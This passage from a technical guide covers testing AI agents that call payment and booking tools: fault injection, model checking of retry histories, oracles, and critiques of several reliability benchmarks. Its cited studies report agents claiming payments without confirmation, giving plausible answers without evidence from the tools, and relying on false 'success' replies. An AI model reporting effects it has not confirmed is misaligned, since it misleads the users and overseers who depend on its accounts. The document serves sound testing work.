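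Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* requires anyone proposing a new feature to link every "must" and "should" in the text to a test or explain why there is none. The requirement exists because tests that arrived late sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant SDKs disagreed. It applies only to behaviour that another program can detect, for instance from the messages or the connection.

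That restriction is sensible for a protocol standard, but it leaves most of the payment untested. The suite can check that a reply has the right request number, but not that the bank moved the money. Each run also tests only one side, so a client that sends amounts in euros and a server that interprets them as cents can both pass.

The developers of `pay_invoice` need their own contract tests. These tests call the payments server without a model and compare its reply with a simulated bank's ledger. Useful cases include an unapproved invoice, an unknown invoice, and a previously used key with a different amount. Checking the reply alone isn't enough, because the audit of benchmark tools found some that report writes they never make.

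### Generated inputs and exhaustive checks

Witnesses, which report what a hop received without running the call, can test the "same meaning" rule. The tester still has to choose inputs that might break it. In property-based testing, a program generates them. The tester states a property, such as

$$\text{decode}(\text{encode}(x)) = x$$

for the two sides of a hop, and the program tries many values of $x$. For `pay_invoice`, these might be payment notes with quotation marks, backslashes, percent signs, line breaks or several thousand characters. When a note fails, the program shortens it until it finds a small example that still fails.

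This test would miss a mistake about units, since 1250 can arrive unchanged at the server and still be processed as cents. To catch that, the tester has to compare the amount in the model's call with the amount in the bank's ledger.

Order and timing call for a different method. A model checker explores every state that a simplified description of a system can reach. The payment exchange is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose each attempt ends in one of three ways: the server pays and confirms (C), it doesn't pay (N), or it pays and the reply gets lost (L). A harness that retries once can then produce seven histories:

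```
C
N, C      N, N      N, L
L, C      L, N      L, L
```

The supplier gets paid twice in two of the histories, "L, C" and "L, L". If the server honours the idempotency key, no history contains a second payment.

Random testing finds the same fault less reliably. If the network loses 1% of requests and 1% of replies, a test of 50 payments has about a 61% chance of producing no duplicate. The exhaustive check always finds the fault, but its result applies only to the simplified description. A real server that deletes its keys too early, for example, would still pay twice.

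### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means causing a chosen failure to see how a system responds. To test a lost reply, the tester lets the simulated bank record the transfer and then cuts the connection:

```python
def test_reply_lost_after_payment():
    fault = cut_connection(after="bank records transfer")
    run = start_agent("Pay INV-2041", fault)

    assert fault.fired
    assert bank.count_transfers("INV-2041") == 1
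    if run.claims_paid:
        assert run.has_confirmation
```

The bank's ledger is the oracle, the independent record used to determine whether the test passed. The harness must not be able to write to it. If the test used the harness's log instead, a harness that recorded two transfers as one payment would pass. Xu kept the target's record of effects in a separate database for this reason.

The oracle also has to check for the right failure. *AgentCheck* requires an agent to detect and report a timeout instead of inventing a value, but an agent could do that and still make the same payment twice.

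The position of the fault matters just as much. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on 20 simulated tasks, such as booking flights and handling returns. The benchmark measures $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$, the probability that all $k$ runs of a task succeed when $\varepsilon$ sets how heavily the instructions are reworded and $\lambda$ sets the level of faults. It defines three profiles with faults:

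| Level | Calls with a fault | Mix of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Light ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 7.5% | Timeouts 40%, slow responses 30%, empty responses 30% |
| Medium ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 17.5% | Timeouts 25%, temporary rate limits 25%, partial responses 20%, changed schemas 15%, outdated data 15% |
| Heavy ($\lambda = 0.3$) | 27.5% | Changed schemas 20%, cascading failures 20%, and 15% each for timeouts, dropped connections, lasting rate limits and partial responses |

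The experiments used only the medium level, two runs per configuration, and two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when all faults were timeouts and in 93.75% when all were rate limits. That is a difference of four runs out of 80 per condition, which could easily be due to chance, though Gupta concludes that agents handle timeouts well and struggle with rate limits.

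A more basic problem is that ReliabilityBench simulates a timeout by returning an error instead of running the tool. A retry is then always safe, so the 98.75% doesn't measure how agents handle cases where the tool runs but its reply is lost. Even if the benchmark tested those cases, comparing final states might miss a duplicate. In a sample task, the calendar stores one entry per time slot, so booking the same meeting twice could leave the same calendar as booking it once. For payments, the oracle has to count the payments made as well as compare final states.

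*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* takes its mix of faults from 57,240 discussions on GitHub. In its experiments, faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of the two models did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. But 91.3% of the mix consists of permanent faults, because people tend to report problems that persist. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in the experiments were temporary or intermittent. The study therefore shows how agents cope with broken tools, but provides very little evidence about whether they retry well.

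IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* injects faults into the model provider's replies as they pass from the model to the harness. It has six types of fault, such as truncated or garbled output, and each can affect either the message text or the tool call. A fault can occur once, on every call, at random, or on the first three calls. These combinations and 17 special cases make 65 configurations.

AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* reports that, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, faults lowered the pass rate on a set of programming problems by 48.6 percentage points in MapCoder, an agent system that passes work through a fixed series of stages. The drop was 18.5 to 24.2 points in three other agent systems. Truncation did the most damage, and only 4.3% of attempts to diagnose it succeeded. Crashes did less damage because the systems detected them and retried.

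In the developers' figures, MapCoder does worst with all four models, but the other three systems change places. For example, MAD loses more than AutoGen with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less with GPT-5.2. The developers conclude that a system's design determines its robustness, but these figures don't support their claim that each system ranks the same with every model.

Most of these tests leave out the third row of the payment matrix, in which the server pays and the reply gets lost:

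| Study | Where the fault occurs | Lost reply after an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta | In place of the tool call, or in its result | No |
| *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* | Between the agent and the MCP server | No |
| AgentChaos | In the model's reply | No |
| Sigdel and Baral | In simulated tools | Partly, since a write can take partial effect before an error |
| Xu | At named points in the harness and the target | Yes |

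### Recorded and live models

A tester can replay recorded model outputs or run the whole agent with a live model. With recorded outputs, the tester can compare two harnesses on exactly the same calls. Replaying them needs no new model calls, so it is practical after every code change. But recorded outputs don't change in response to a new fault, so a replay won't reveal a duplicate that a reworded retry would cause.

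*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tested recovery policies in a controlled simulation and then with a live model. In the simulation, each policy faced the same faults on the same 100 tasks. A policy that matched its response to the type of failure completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for plain retries. When each policy had only one recovery attempt, the gap widened to 94.0% versus 85.3%. A smaller test then checked that the policy could still operate when a live model chose the tools and wrote the arguments.

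For `pay_invoice`, a good compromise is to collect live models' responses to timeouts, including reworded retries, and add them to the recorded cases. Live runs are still necessary whenever the model changes.

Both kinds of test need fault-free controls. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* ran each task without the injector, with an injector that passed everything through, and with faults. Agents gave a plausible answer without evidence from the tools in 27 of the 450 runs with faults, and in 21 of the 450 runs with the pass-through injector. Without that control, a reader could have attributed all 27 to the faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also uses controls, with the same inputs for the faulty and fault-free runs.

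The tester also has to record whether each fault occurred. In the MCP study, 55 of the 450 runs assigned to the fault condition received no fault, 29 of them because the agent never called a tool. Leaving out all 55 increases the measured drop in task scores from 60% to 67%. It also changes the mix of tasks, because tasks that an agent can do without tools differ from the rest, so it is best to report both figures.

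Repeated runs are necessary because a live model doesn't make the same mistake every time. If a failure has probability $r$ per run, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

It takes 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time, and 299 for one that occurs 1% of the time. If 20 independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be nearly 14%, at 95% confidence. Repeating a recorded call 20 times on a deterministic harness doesn't count as 20 independent runs.

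### Whether a test supports its conclusion

Suppose an airline's tool replies "success" without changing a booking, and the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed. The agent may not have seen any evidence that the reply was false, in which case a tester would be wrong to conclude that it ignored the evidence.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, make this distinction precise. Let $T_E$ be the step at which the agent has received enough information to contradict the false reply, and $T_S$ the step at which it first uses the affected fact. A run can show that an agent relied on a false reply despite timely evidence only if

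$$T_E < T_S$$

The researchers included a case only if an agent could have obtained the contradicting evidence in time through its normal tools. They then checked whether it did so. Their study covers 1,191 runs with four types of fault and five models. The results for the suppressed booking change, with one run per model and case, were:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Relied on the false reply |
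|---|---|---|
| Before using the reply | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Overall, agents relied on the false reply in 101 of 141 runs (72%), which is a fair measure of how far the fault spread. Only the first row shows how agents respond to contradicting evidence, and the rate there is 30%. One model relied on the reply in all 30 of its runs but never saw the unchanged booking, so its 100% rate doesn't show that it ignores contradicting evidence.

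The interface strongly influenced whether agents checked the booking. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back, agents did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61. Reliance on the false reply rose from 76 runs to all 115. For `pay_invoice`, this suggests testing a reply that tells the agent how to check the payment.

He and colleagues also distinguish preventing an error from correcting it later. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged booking too late, 26 no longer endorsed the false reply by the end. Such a correction tells the customer the truth but doesn't change the flight, so a test report should count repaired effects separately from corrected replies.

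Automated scoring handled these distinctions poorly. In the relevant runs, the best method was only 51% accurate at finding the exact step at which an agent first relied on a fault. Another method inferred invariants from normal database states and looked for violations. It raised no false alarms in 40 fault-free runs, but it flagged 29 of 32 runs in which the agent had encountered the fault without relying on it. Such invariants are useful for detecting a broken interface, but not for judging how the agent responded.

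### Limits of such tests

Developers usually can't see some of the relevant state, such as the model's raw output before the provider's software parses it, or the bank's queue of overnight transfers. A simulated bank makes the queue visible, but the tests are then only as reliable as the simulation. Developers can check some of the simulation's assumptions by sending a small payment to a test account at the real bank.

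The injected faults may also be unrealistic. ReliabilityBench sets a fault rate per call, but real outages tend to affect many calls in a row. Faults taken from a company's own logs would be more representative, though the logs will lack silent faults.

The number of test runs grows quickly when faults are combined. A task with six calls and ten possible faults per call needs 60 runs to cover every single fault, 1,500 for every pair on different calls, and 20,000 for every set of three on different calls. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) mentions two older approaches from distributed systems. FATE explores combinations of failures at the points where a program reads or writes data. Lineage-driven fault injection targets the dependencies whose loss is most likely to overturn a correct outcome. For an agent that checks the weather and pays a supplier, the second approach would concentrate on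 the payment and its confirmation.

Finally, the contract itself may be wrong. Suppose it forbids a second payment on any invoice, but one supplier accepts payment in two instalments. A test based on the contract would pass a server that blocks the second instalment. Repeating the test won't reveal this mistake, so someone who knows how the company pays its suppliers should review the rules and a few worked examples.

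### What a test report should disclose

A reader should be able to tell which system the testers used, which faults occurred, and what each percentage is a percentage of. For the lost-reply test, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, harness and payments server, the operating system, and how the harness sends calls |
| Contract | Amounts are in euros, each key stands for one payment, and new payments are visible to queries within ten minutes |
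| Fault | The connection closes after the simulated bank records the transfer |
| Model outputs | Live, with a new run for each trial |
| Exposure | 200 runs planned, 188 with the fault, 12 in which the agent never called the tool |
| Controls | 200 runs with the injector in place and no fault |
| Oracle | The simulated bank's ledger, which the harness can't change |
| One effect | Duplicate payments in 0 of 188 runs, so the rate is probably below 1.6% |
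| Confirmed claim | Unconfirmed reports of payment in 9 of 188 runs |
| Progress | 171 invoices settled, 17 referred to a clerk |
| Not tested | Several agents at once, outages longer than an hour, the real bank |
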